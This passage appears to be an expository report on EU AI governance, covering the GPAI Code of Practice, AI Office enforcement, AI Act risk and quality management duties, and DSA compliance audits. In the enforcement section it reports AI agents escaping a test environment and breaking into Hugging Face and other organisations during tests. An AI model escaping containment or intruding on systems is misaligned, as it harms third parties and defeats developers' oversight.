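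The AI Office could reply that the head of research decides the pay and promotion of the people who judge her work, and that Measure 8.3 lists the independence of such staff as a sign of a healthy culture. Internal audit doesn't solve this, because it may take place months after the release. Much would depend on whether the monitoring team can, in practice, raise concerns without going through her.

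The company could also quickly restore the presumption by moving the team to a general counsel who knows little about AI and defers to the head of research. This change would be cosmetic and might make the monitoring worse. If the company had 150 employees and qualified for the relaxed condition, it would not need to move anyone, because that condition only requires that an executive be assigned the task.

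### Changes from the third draft

The Code's drafters released a third draft in March 2025 and finished the text in July. They cut the safety and security commitments from sixteen to ten, partly by merging them. For example, they moved the yearly review of the company's framework from a separate commitment into the commitment to have a framework. The commitment on responsibility kept its three parts, on roles, resources and culture.

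The final Code weakened protections for whistleblowers even more. The third draft included a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who gave the authorities information about systemic risks. In the final text, non-retaliation is the last of seven examples of a healthy risk culture under Measure 8.3. A signatory that punished a whistleblower could therefore argue that it had promised only a healthy risk culture, and that its culture was otherwise healthy.

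Workers in the EU also have some protection under the EU's whistleblower directive, which the Code does not change. But the Code's drafting chairs, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, described current legal protections as limited and asked the AI Office for a dedicated reporting channel with anonymous communication. The AI Office now has one, which Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes as a secure inbox where engineers, contractors and compliance staff can report and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Anonymity helps whistleblowers avoid retaliation, but it protects them less when few people at the company knew about the problem.

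### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, in August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a web page the Commission updates, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, while an earlier Commission list had 28. Most of the companies no longer listed are little known. The total matters little for Commitment 8 because the safety chapter applies to only a handful of signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI have all signed.

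xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the safety and security chapter alone. It therefore accepts Commitment 8 in full, but has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act still applies to any Meta model that poses systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares Meta's own framework, and those of four other developers, with Measures 8.1 and 8.2 of the Code. A framework like Meta's could be a starting point for showing compliance by other means, although the Commission does not have to accept it.

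DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the Commission's list either.

### Powers and penalties

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for another year, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

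Under Article 101, the maximum fine for a model provider is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, or about eleven days of sales. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. Consistent with this, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories expected smaller fines and lighter scrutiny.

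The power to keep a model off the market is probably a stronger deterrent than fines. Edwin Weijdema of Veeam, a software company, told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

A Commission regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 sets out the enforcement procedure. As Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) shows, the Commission can demand access to a model's source code, weights and the infrastructure that runs it. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal its evaluators' activity. In urgent cases, it can block a model from the market on a preliminary finding of infringement, before it opens proceedings. A provider gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine,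 and the Commission normally has five years after the conduct to impose one.

These powers are better suited to inspecting a model than a company. The AI Office cannot learn from a model's weights whether the chief executive overruled the risk officer. To find that out, it depends on the company's documents and on employees who are willing to talk.

### Enforcement so far

The enforcement powers arrived just after two serious incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official as confirming that both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public. The Commission has since taken these steps:

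- In late August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so his date is probably the better one. One set of questions covered safety and security. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.
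- On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson reminded developers that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.
- On 9 October, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on incidents in which developers lost control of models. The same day, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms as recipients of requests.
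- On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had since changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

By early December, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings, model evaluations or fines. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays an October Euronews report that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but could not verify it. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November that an investigation could follow the requests for information. Euronews therefore probably used "investigation" to mean that officials were requesting information.

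Virkkunen has said that the August safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The November questions concern incidents and how the companies responded. Neither set is about the division of responsibility under Commitment 8, but the answers could reveal a lot about it. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies report incidents but are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission has learned of some cases from the press. If she is right, clear ownership has not been enough, because the Code makes the risk owner responsible for managing the response to serious incidents, and the risk owner can't respond to incidents that nobody has noticed.

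A dispute over the Act's exemption for research could narrow the Commission's reach. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope, and both incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development, and the Code requires signatories to manage risk before and after release. If the lawyers are right, the Act's duties might not cover some of the head of research's riskiest decisions, which concern models not yet available outside the company.

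### Objections from industry and safety groups

Before the Code appeared, more than 45 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to postpone the Act by two years. The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reports that they found the rules unclear, and that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, had called the Code unworkable. The Commission refused. Google and Mistral AI then signed the Code, which suggests they found the final text tolerable, or at least preferred signing to not signing.

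Meta's complaint that the Code exceeds the law has some merit for Commitment 8, since Article 55 mentions none of the committees or job titles in that commitment. The Commission can answer that no company has to sign, but that choice is less free if refusing brings closer scrutiny and larger fines. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That overstates the pressure, because Meta declined and has the same duties under the Act as other providers. The better defence of the Code is that, without it, each provider would have to guess what the AI Office would accept as adequate risk management.

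Safety groups have the opposite worry. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, and to follow its requests for information with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. ALLAI, a Dutch responsible-AI organisation, objects that emerging best practice in safety is often merely technical and neglects ethical, legal and social questions. Commitment 8 does little to correct this, since engineers could hold all four jobs.

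The Commission can reply that it has had its powers for only a few months, and that it makes sense to ask for documents before demanding access to a model. Its staffing is harder to defend. The drafting chairs recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the whole team implementing the Act, but Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe in June 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. If the safety chapter applies to between 5 and 15 companies, as the chairs assumed, the office has roughly three to eight safety staff per company to read the frameworks, test the models, follow up on incidents and check whether the company listens to its risk officer.

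## Risk and quality management systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates how providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, organise their internal work. The provider is usually the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. Article 9 requires it to manage the system's risks for as long as people use the system. Article 17 requires a quality management system, a set of documented policies, procedures and responsibilities meant to make the product consistently meet the Act's requirements. Neither duty applies before December 2027. Manufacturers of medical devices have worked under similar duties for decades.

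### When a developer becomes a provider

Under the EU AI Act, some AI systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that existing EU law requires a third party to assess. Others are high-risk because their purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, biometrics (such as facial recognition) and essential services such as credit. A company can argue that its Annex III system is exempt because it poses no significant risk, but systems that profile people cannot be exempted, so makers of hiring and credit-scoring tools can rarely use this exception.

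Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, whether an AI system is high-risk depends mainly on the purpose the provider intends. According to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, evidence of that purpose includes sales material as well as technical documents, and a provider whose system has many intended uses should describe them all. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, another summary of the guidelines, adds that human review of the output does not change a system's status. Several linked AI systems count as one if together they materially influence a decision about an individual.

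A company that trains a general-purpose model is not automatically the provider of a high-risk system. If a start-up builds a CV-screening tool on a language model that it rents from OpenAI, and sells the tool under its own name, the start-up is the provider. OpenAI would become a provider if it marketed its own hiring assistant. Under Article 25, an employer that repurposes an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants can also become one.

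### Article 9's risk management cycle

Article 9 describes a cycle that the provider must plan, document and repeat throughout the system's life:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks from intended use and from foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their CVs.
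3. Evaluate further risks that emerge from data collected after the system goes on sale.
4. Adopt measures aimed at the risks identified.

The provider must first remove or reduce a risk through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for what remains, and then give customers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, and it must judge the remaining risk acceptable. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information.

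Suppose the start-up decides beforehand that its tool must shortlist women at no less than 90% of the rate for similarly qualified men. The tool fails its first test because it shortlists 30% of the men and 24% of the women, a ratio of 80%. The engineers find that it marks applicants down for career breaks. After they correct this, it shortlists 28% of the women, a ratio of 93%. The instructions warn employers not to treat the ranking as a decision. Six months after launch, complaints suggest that the tool ranks older applicants too low for part-time jobs, and the start-up begins the cycle again.

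The start-up chose the 90% threshold itself. The first version would have passed with a threshold of 75%. The threshold must be appropriate to the tool's purpose, so an authority could object to 75%, but Article 9 doesn't specify a figure.

### Article 17's accountability framework

The quality management system surrounds this cycle with the rest of the company's procedures. The current text of the law, in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17*, lists thirteen elements. Five are mostly technical and concern design, quality control, testing, technical specifications and data. The other eight affect how the company governs itself:

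- a strategy for complying with the Act, including how the company handles changes to the system
- the risk management system from Article 9
- monitoring of the system after sale
- procedures for reporting serious incidents
- communication with authorities, customers and others
- record-keeping
- management of resources, including security of supply
- an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for everything on the list

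The accountability framework matters most for governance, because without it the other twelve elements could be procedures that nobody has to carry out. But Article 17 covers it in a single clause, which does not mention a board committee, a risk officer independent of product development or an internal auditor. All three appear in some form in Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, evidently thought the clause needed explaining, since its quality management guideline has about seven pages on it and only one or two each on communication, documentation and resources.

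CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October draft of a European standard for quality management systems, gives the most detailed account of what the clause might require. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to write the standard. Under the draft, top management must make someone responsible for keeping the system in line with the standard and reporting on its performance. It must also assign responsibility for reviewing legal requirements and following the technical state of the art. Someone in a "specific role" must oversee risk management and approve risk control measures.

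The draft does not require the person in that role to be independent of the business, so the head of product, whose bonus may depend on the launch date, could approve the risk controls. It also does not require internal audits, though it suggests that management reviews consider audit results, and it makes a confidential channel for staff concerns optional. Of the four functions of a full risk governance system, the draft is strong on ownership and gives top management some oversight, but it largely leaves independent challenge and assurance to the company's discretion.

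### Small firms and banks

Article 17(2) lets a provider scale its quality management system to the size of its organisation. The Act originally made this rule for all providers, and the amended text now names smaller companies, up to small mid-caps, among those that should benefit. Providers must still apply whatever rigour is needed for the AI system to comply. A company of ten people can therefore give one person several roles and write shorter procedures, but it cannot use its size as a reason to skip testing for discrimination. The draft standard does not cover Article 17(2), so small firms must work out for themselves how much they can simplify.

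A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system can rely mostly on the internal governance that financial law requires of it. Under Article 17(4), complying with those rules counts as having a quality management system, except for risk management under Article 9, post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents. The bank's existing committees and reporting lines can therefore serve as its accountability framework. This is sensible because banks have far more elaborate governance than Article 17 demands, but that governance developed to protect the bank's soundness. A risk committee used to assessing whether borrowers will repay may not check whether the model wrongly rejects creditworthy applicants. A software company that sells credit scores to banks cannot rely on Article 17(4) unless financial law imposes such governance rules on it too.

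### Self-assessment and outside audit

Article 43 determines who checks the provider's work. Providers of hiring and credit tools assess themselves under Annex VI, and nobody outside the company has to read its procedures before it starts selling. Providers verify that their quality management system meets Article 17, examine the technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and check that the design process and the monitoring plan match the documentation. They then sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and register the system in an EU database.

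Under Annex VII, a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised, assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, then carries out periodic audits. Biometrics is the only Annex III area where this can be required. Even there, a provider may choose self-assessment if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission requests and endorses. AI in products such as toys and medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that a manufacturer cannot escape high-risk status by choosing self-assessment where product law allows it.

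### The standards so far

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Adam Leon Smith explains in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that this presumption begins only when the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, not when the standards bodies publish it. Smith adds that those bodies could in theory adopt a standard that was gibberish. The Commission therefore reviews each standard before the Journal cites it.

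The quality management standard has passed that review and is now EN 18286:2026 (formerly the draft prEN 18286). According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. The draft covered the risk management element only for providers whose risk management system already complies with Article 9, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything" is premature.

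The standard for that system, prEN 18228, is unfinished. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that every requested standard except the one on quality management was still in development. The quality management draft borrows terms from prEN 18228, and these suggest that prEN 18228 will define risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, as is usual in product safety, and count interference with fundamental rights as harm. A provider would judge the severity of such interference by how many people it affects, whether it is reversible, and whether the victims are children or otherwise especially vulnerable. The provider would not have to express severity as a number.

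It is also not entirely clear what a provider gains from the citation of EN 18286. In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. The draft standard nevertheless states that the presumption also covers Article 17. In practice, however, an authority would find it awkward to fault a company for following a standard that the Commission had endorsed.

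Many companies already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023. The certificate is not enough to meet Article 17, mainly because ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a harmonised standard under the Act and so gives no presumption of conformity. It also lets an organisation set its own objectives for AI, whereas the draft European standard defines quality as compliance with the Act. The draft's comparison of the two standards lists no ISO/IEC 42001 clause that corresponds to the draft's compliance strategy or its chapter on suppliers, changes, monitoring and incident reports. A certified company can still reuse much of its paperwork on leadership, training and documents. ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter on one point, since it requires internal audits.

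### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The missing standards are a large part of why these duties do not yet apply. The standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. The EU then passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
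|---|---|---|
| Annex III purposes, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus also simplified documentation for smaller companies, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office and a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which should help a company test a hiring tool for ethnic discrimination.

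Systems already in service before the new dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains. This gives companies an incentive to launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and then leave its design alone. Few software companies could do that for long, but the exemption might discourage some from making large improvements, including ones that would make the tool fairer.

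### A CV-screening company starts from nothing

Suppose the start-up has 30 employees and annual turnover of €3 million, and wants to launch its tool in January 2028. It has good engineers but almost no written procedures. The table follows Article 17 and the October 2025 draft standard, which may differ in detail from the final version. The start-up chose the job titles.

| Document | Contents | Responsible | When to review |
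|---|---|---|---|
| Quality manual | Scope, quality policy, measurable objectives, everyone's responsibilities | Quality manager | At planned intervals, with the chief executive |
| Compliance strategy | Each legal requirement and how the company meets it | Quality manager | When the law or a standard changes |
| Risk file | Risks, controls and remaining risk | Head of product | Before launch, after changes and when new data arrive |
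| Data procedures | Where CVs come from; how staff label, store and delete them | Head of engineering | When the data change |
| Test plans and results | Methods, pass marks and conclusions | Head of engineering | Before launch and each later version |
| Supplier file | Checks on the company that supplies the language model | Head of engineering | At planned intervals |
| Technical documentation and instructions | How the tool works and how employers must supervise it | Head of product | With each version |
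| Monitoring plan | Logs, complaints and employers' feedback | Customer support manager | At planned intervals |
| Incident procedure | Who investigates, who reports and by when | Quality manager | After any serious incident |

The chief executive approves the quality policy, provides the staff and time, and appoints the quality manager, who reports to her. The head of product approves the risk controls. The start-up may pay an outside lawyer to follow changes in the law, but remains responsible if the lawyer misses one. The start-up also needs records showing that the people in these roles are competent.

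Before launch, the company reviews whether its requirements for the tool are complete, validates the tool against them and carries out the Annex VI self-assessment. The draft recommends consulting people the tool may affect, and describes consulting workers and their representatives as essential for recruitment systems. But that description appears in an example attached to a recommendation, so a company could skip the consultation and still conform.

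Serious incidents after launch can include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as anti-discrimination laws. Under the draft, the company has at most 15 days to report most serious incidents, and less time for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. If the investigation shows that the quality management system was inadequate, the company must review it without waiting for the next planned review.

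The weak point is that the head of product, who wants to launch the tool, also approves its risk controls. The start-up could cheaply add a check by having the quality manager, who has no sales target, countersign the risk file.

### What it might cost

The best-known estimate comes from a 2021 study for the Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*. It put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance. The initial cost would be 6 to 11% of the start-up's annual turnover. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, claimed the same year that a small company with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Some of the study's researchers objected that this assumed no company already had a quality system.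 The objection is fair for a medical-device manufacturer, but not for the start-up, which has none. All these figures predate the standard by about five years, so they are only a rough guide.

The fine for non-compliance may be smaller than the cost of complying. Article 99 caps fines for breaches of a provider's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, the same figures as for general-purpose models, but for small and medium-sized companies the lower of the two is the limit. The start-up's maximum fine for one infringement is therefore €90,000, less than half the lowest estimate for building the system. An authority can also order a company to withdraw its product, and large employers may refuse to buy a tool without proper documentation. For a company with one product, these risks are probably stronger reasons to comply than the fine.

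### The medical-device precedent

Medical devices are the closest precedent, and the record there is mixed. Quality management has become routine in that industry, but it failed badly in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system and made repeated visits, but it announced them and the company hid the evidence. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

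The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices responded by requiring unannounced audits at least once every five years. It also requires each manufacturer to have a qualified person responsible for regulatory compliance, and protects that person from any disadvantage for doing the job properly. The AI Act does not require an equivalent post, and it does not subject providers of hiring tools to audits by a notified body.

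The precedent also suggests that the AI timetable could slip again. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many older medical devices until 2027 or 2028 to meet the new rules, partly because notified bodies could not keep up. Standards have also arrived slowly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/193* (2026) was still amending a 2021 list of medical-device standards in January 2026. Most Annex III providers can assess themselves instead of waiting for a notified body, but they still need standards to assess themselves against.

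### Product-safety law without settled tests

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the Act's borrowing from product-safety law. They argued that the Act hands much of the real rule-making to standards bodies, which have little experience of fundamental rights. Engineers can calculate the load at which a lift cable breaks and agree on how to test it, but there is no comparable test for whether a hiring tool is fair. A developer could aim for equal shortlisting rates for men and women, or for equal error rates among qualified applicants, but it generally can't achieve both when the groups differ in their qualifications. Choosing between them is a political and moral question that a technical committee is poorly suited to settle.

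The way the committees work makes this harder to defend. In November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman called for more transparency from the organisations that write the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission does have some control, since EU officials attend the committee's meetings without drafting and the Commission reviews the finished text (European Commission, *General FAQ*). This may catch a standard that contradicts the Act, but the Act doesn't specify how much unequal treatment is acceptable, so officials have little to compare a threshold with.

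The lack of settled tests is also the main argument for regulating management, as it was for meat plants. If legislators had waited for an agreed measure of fairness, hiring tools would have gone without these rules for much longer. But meat plants had inspectors and Salmonella tests as well as plans. The provider of a hiring tool writes the plan, picks the threshold, appoints the person who approves the risk controls and assesses the result itself. Much therefore depends on whether national authorities read the files after the tools go on sale and are willing to tell a company that its threshold was too low.

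## The compliance function required by the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services to have an outside audit every year and a head of compliance whom they can dismiss only with their management body's approval. The AI Act imposes neither requirement on companies that sell hiring tools. The DSA duties have applied since August 2023, and the services have published two rounds of audits. The EU's newer AI rules have no comparable record yet.

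### AI developers under the Act

The duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Google, Meta and Microsoft each run at least two such services, and the social network X belongs to the same group as xAI.

OpenAI joined them on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Act, the first AI chatbot to be included (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI had reported 159 million monthly users for the six months to March 2026 (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*), far above the threshold.

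The harder question was whether a chatbot that composes an answer, instead of returning a list of links, is a search engine. *Searching for Answers* (2026), a legal commentary published on Verfassungsblog six months earlier, argued that it is, because the law should look at the function a service performs. The Commission reached the same conclusion.

OpenAI needs a compliance function and a first assessment of ChatGPT's risks by January 2027. X published its first audit about 15 months after its duties began, so the first audit of ChatGPT will probably appear in spring 2028.

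Because the designation covers ChatGPT as a service, OpenAI's head of compliance will have a clear mandate to question how ChatGPT answers teenagers. Her mandate will be much weaker for experiments on unreleased models, such as the test from which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a provider that manages the risks of a model in a designated service under the DSA is presumed to fulfil the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. OpenAI might argue that this spares it some duplicate work on ChatGPT. Help with building weapons would probably fall under the exception, although someone could argue that it is a risk to public security, which the DSA covers.

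### What Article 41 requires

Article 41 requires a compliance function that is independent of the company's operational functions, such as engineering and sales. The function must have enough authority, stature and resources to monitor compliance, and access to the management body. Its head must be an independent senior manager with distinct responsibility for the function. The head reports directly to the management body and may warn it about systemic risks or breaches of the Act. Removing the head requires that body's prior approval, according to Prighter's online copy of the chapter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The Code of Practice does not require such approval to remove its independent monitoring executive.

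The compliance officers have these tasks:

- cooperate with the Commission and the national regulator
- ensure that the company identifies and reports its systemic risks, and takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them
- organise and supervise the company's part in the yearly audit
- inform and advise managers and staff about their obligations
- monitor compliance with the Act and with any codes of conduct that the company has joined

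Article 41 requires compliance officers to "ensure" that risks are reduced, but it doesn't give them the power to do so. A head of compliance can report that a feature is harmful, but she can't order engineers to fix it or veto its launch. If the management body listens to her and launches the feature anyway, it may have breached the duty to reduce risks, but it has respected her role.

The management body must define and oversee the arrangements that keep the compliance function independent, and it is accountable for them. At least once a year, it must approve and review the company's strategies and policies on systemic risk. It must also spend enough time on risk management, take an active part in decisions about it and provide adequate resources, so directors who approve a good policy without discussing it would not meet these duties.

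### The banking original

Most of this comes from EU banking law. The Capital Requirements Directive of 2013, adopted after the financial crisis, requires banks to have a risk management function with almost the same features. That function must be independent of operations and have enough "authority, stature, resources" and access to the management body. Its head must be an independent senior manager whom the bank cannot remove without approval. The directive's rules on the management body's time, active involvement and review of risk policies are also close to those in Article 41. The wording is too similar to be a coincidence, although *DSA Recital 99* doesn't mention banks and justifies the compliance function by the complexity of these services and the risks they present to society.

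The DSA changes the banking rule on removal in a way that weakens the protection. A bank's management body must approve the removal of the risk officer "in its supervisory function", that is, as a board. The DSA requires approval from the management body but doesn't specify that function. Suppose a company's management body consists of three executives, one of whom runs product development. If the head of compliance keeps objecting to his launches, he and a colleague could vote to remove her and satisfy Article 41. She might have a complaint under the DSA's general ban on conflicts of interest, but a bank's risk officer has a clearer rule to rely on.

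The DSA also gives the job to a compliance function instead of a risk function. A risk officer asks whether a danger is acceptable, while a compliance officer usually asks whether the company has obeyed a rule. The DSA partly narrows this difference by making compliance officers responsible for systemic risk, but it does not adopt the use of examiners from bank regulation.

### From risk assessment to audit

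Suppose OpenAI wants ChatGPT to start conversations with users who have not written to it for a few days. Article 34 requires a risk assessment every year, and another before the company deploys a feature likely to have a critical impact on its risks. The head of compliance would have to consider whether this feature meets that test. If it does, the company must assess in advance such risks as whether lonely teenagers might become dependent on ChatGPT. The company must keep the supporting documents for at least three years.

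Article 35 then requires OpenAI to take measures that fit the risks. It could switch the feature off for minors, limit how often ChatGPT writes, or drop the idea. The compliance officers must make sure that the company takes reasonable measures, and the management body must be involved in the decision.

Under Article 37, an independent auditor examines the company's compliance with its duties at least once a year, at the company's expense. The auditor gives each duty one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. A negative opinion on any duty makes the overall opinion negative. The company then has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations, and must either carry them out or explain why it won't.

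X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) illustrates both kinds of response. X repaired a contact page for public authorities that its auditor had found hard to use. But it rejected a recommendation to apply its rules in the same way regardless of an account's follower count, arguing that posts from accounts with many followers spread further and so need priority in moderation.

The Act restricts auditors' other business with the company, bars fees that depend on the result, and limits how many years one firm can audit the company. The company still chooses and pays the auditor. The head of compliance also supervises the company's part in the audit, which assesses the compliance function itself.

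### What the auditors found

X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) gives the most detailed public account of a compliance function under the Act. FTI Consulting carried out the audit, which was X's first. X set up the function in 2023 and appointed its current compliance officer in March 2024, more than halfway through the audit period. The officer reported to the chief executive.

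FTI gave a positive opinion on the compliance function's independence and authority, but wrote that it was unclear whether the function had enough authority and stature, because the business had repeatedly delayed responding to compliance requests. FTI suggested that the business might still have been adapting to the new law. In its summary, FTI advised X to strengthen the function's ability to influence decisions.

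FTI was less satisfied with the management body. X could show that its leaders received updates on risk management but not that they actively took part in decisions. X had redacted the documents about how its leaders approved and reviewed the risk assessment, and it gave FTI no evidence about resources. FTI recommended keeping full minutes of all risk assessment reviews. It still recorded "positive with comments" because it had seen no evidence of a breach, but it admitted that it could not reach reasonable assurance on the point.

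The table sets FTI's opinions beside the results for 23 services in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

| Article 41 | Subject | FTI on X, 2024 | Fully positive opinions across services, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) | Independence, authority, resources and access | Positive | 96% |
| (2) | Qualifications, reporting line and removal of the head | Positive with comments | 92% |
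| (3) | Officers' tasks | Positive | 92% |
| (4) | Giving the authorities the head's contact details | Positive | 96% |
| (5) | Management body's accountability for the arrangements | Positive | 92% |
| (6) | Yearly review of risk policies | Positive | 92% |
| (7) | Management body's time, involvement and resources | Positive with comments | 88% |

All the negative audit opinions on Article 41 in 2025 concerned one platform, unnamed by KPMG, that lacked a clear compliance structure. At other platforms, the auditors mostly criticised gaps in paperwork, such as missing approvals from the head of compliance and thin evidence of that person's role and reporting lines. In the first year, the rules on the head of compliance drew more remarks than any other part of Article 41, including complaints that a company had no formally established management body.

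Three other companies did well:

- Stripchat, an adult video site, received a positive opinion on every duty in 2025, including Article 41.
- Snapchat received no negative opinions that year, though it did receive some comments.
- Meta (2024) lists five adverse findings for Facebook and Instagram in the first round, and none concerned the compliance function. They were about missing context in its library of advertisements, a missing option in Facebook Dating and gaps in a transparency report. Meta had already fixed the first two problems and was working on the last.

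Meta's list is the company's own summary. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025), the auditors did not give an ordinary overall opinion on either of Meta's services, because the Commission was investigating both.

### How auditors reach a positive opinion

These results are less impressive given what FTI accepted as evidence. One of the compliance officers' tasks is to ensure that the company takes effective measures against its risks. FTI gave X a positive opinion on this requirement because X had assigned the task to its compliance officer, even though FTI found in the same report that X's measures against systemic risk were ineffective and its risk assessment was not rigorous enough.

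FTI's opinion on the yearly review of risk policies has a similar weakness. Article 41 requires the management body to approve and review those policies. As evidence, FTI describes X sending documents to the Commission, somewhat late, which shows little about what the management body did. Deloitte found that the review duty and the duty to name a contact point for the authorities, which a company can meet with an email address, had the most positive results of all in the first year.

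The 2025 figures follow the same pattern across the industry. KPMG reports that 92% of the opinions on the officers' tasks were fully positive, compared with 32% on identifying risks and 30% on reducing them. Including opinions that were "positive with comments" raises the last two figures to 77% and 73%, and much of the remainder comes from auditors who reached no conclusion because of Commission investigations. An officer can do her job well, warn the management body and be overruled, and the company would still comply with Article 41, so the difference does not prove that the compliance officers serve no purpose.

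Another difficulty is that auditors depend on the people they audit. FTI's confidence in X's compliance function rested partly on how open the function was and how readily it provided documents. This is reasonable evidence that the function cooperates with auditors, but poor evidence that X's engineers listen to the function.

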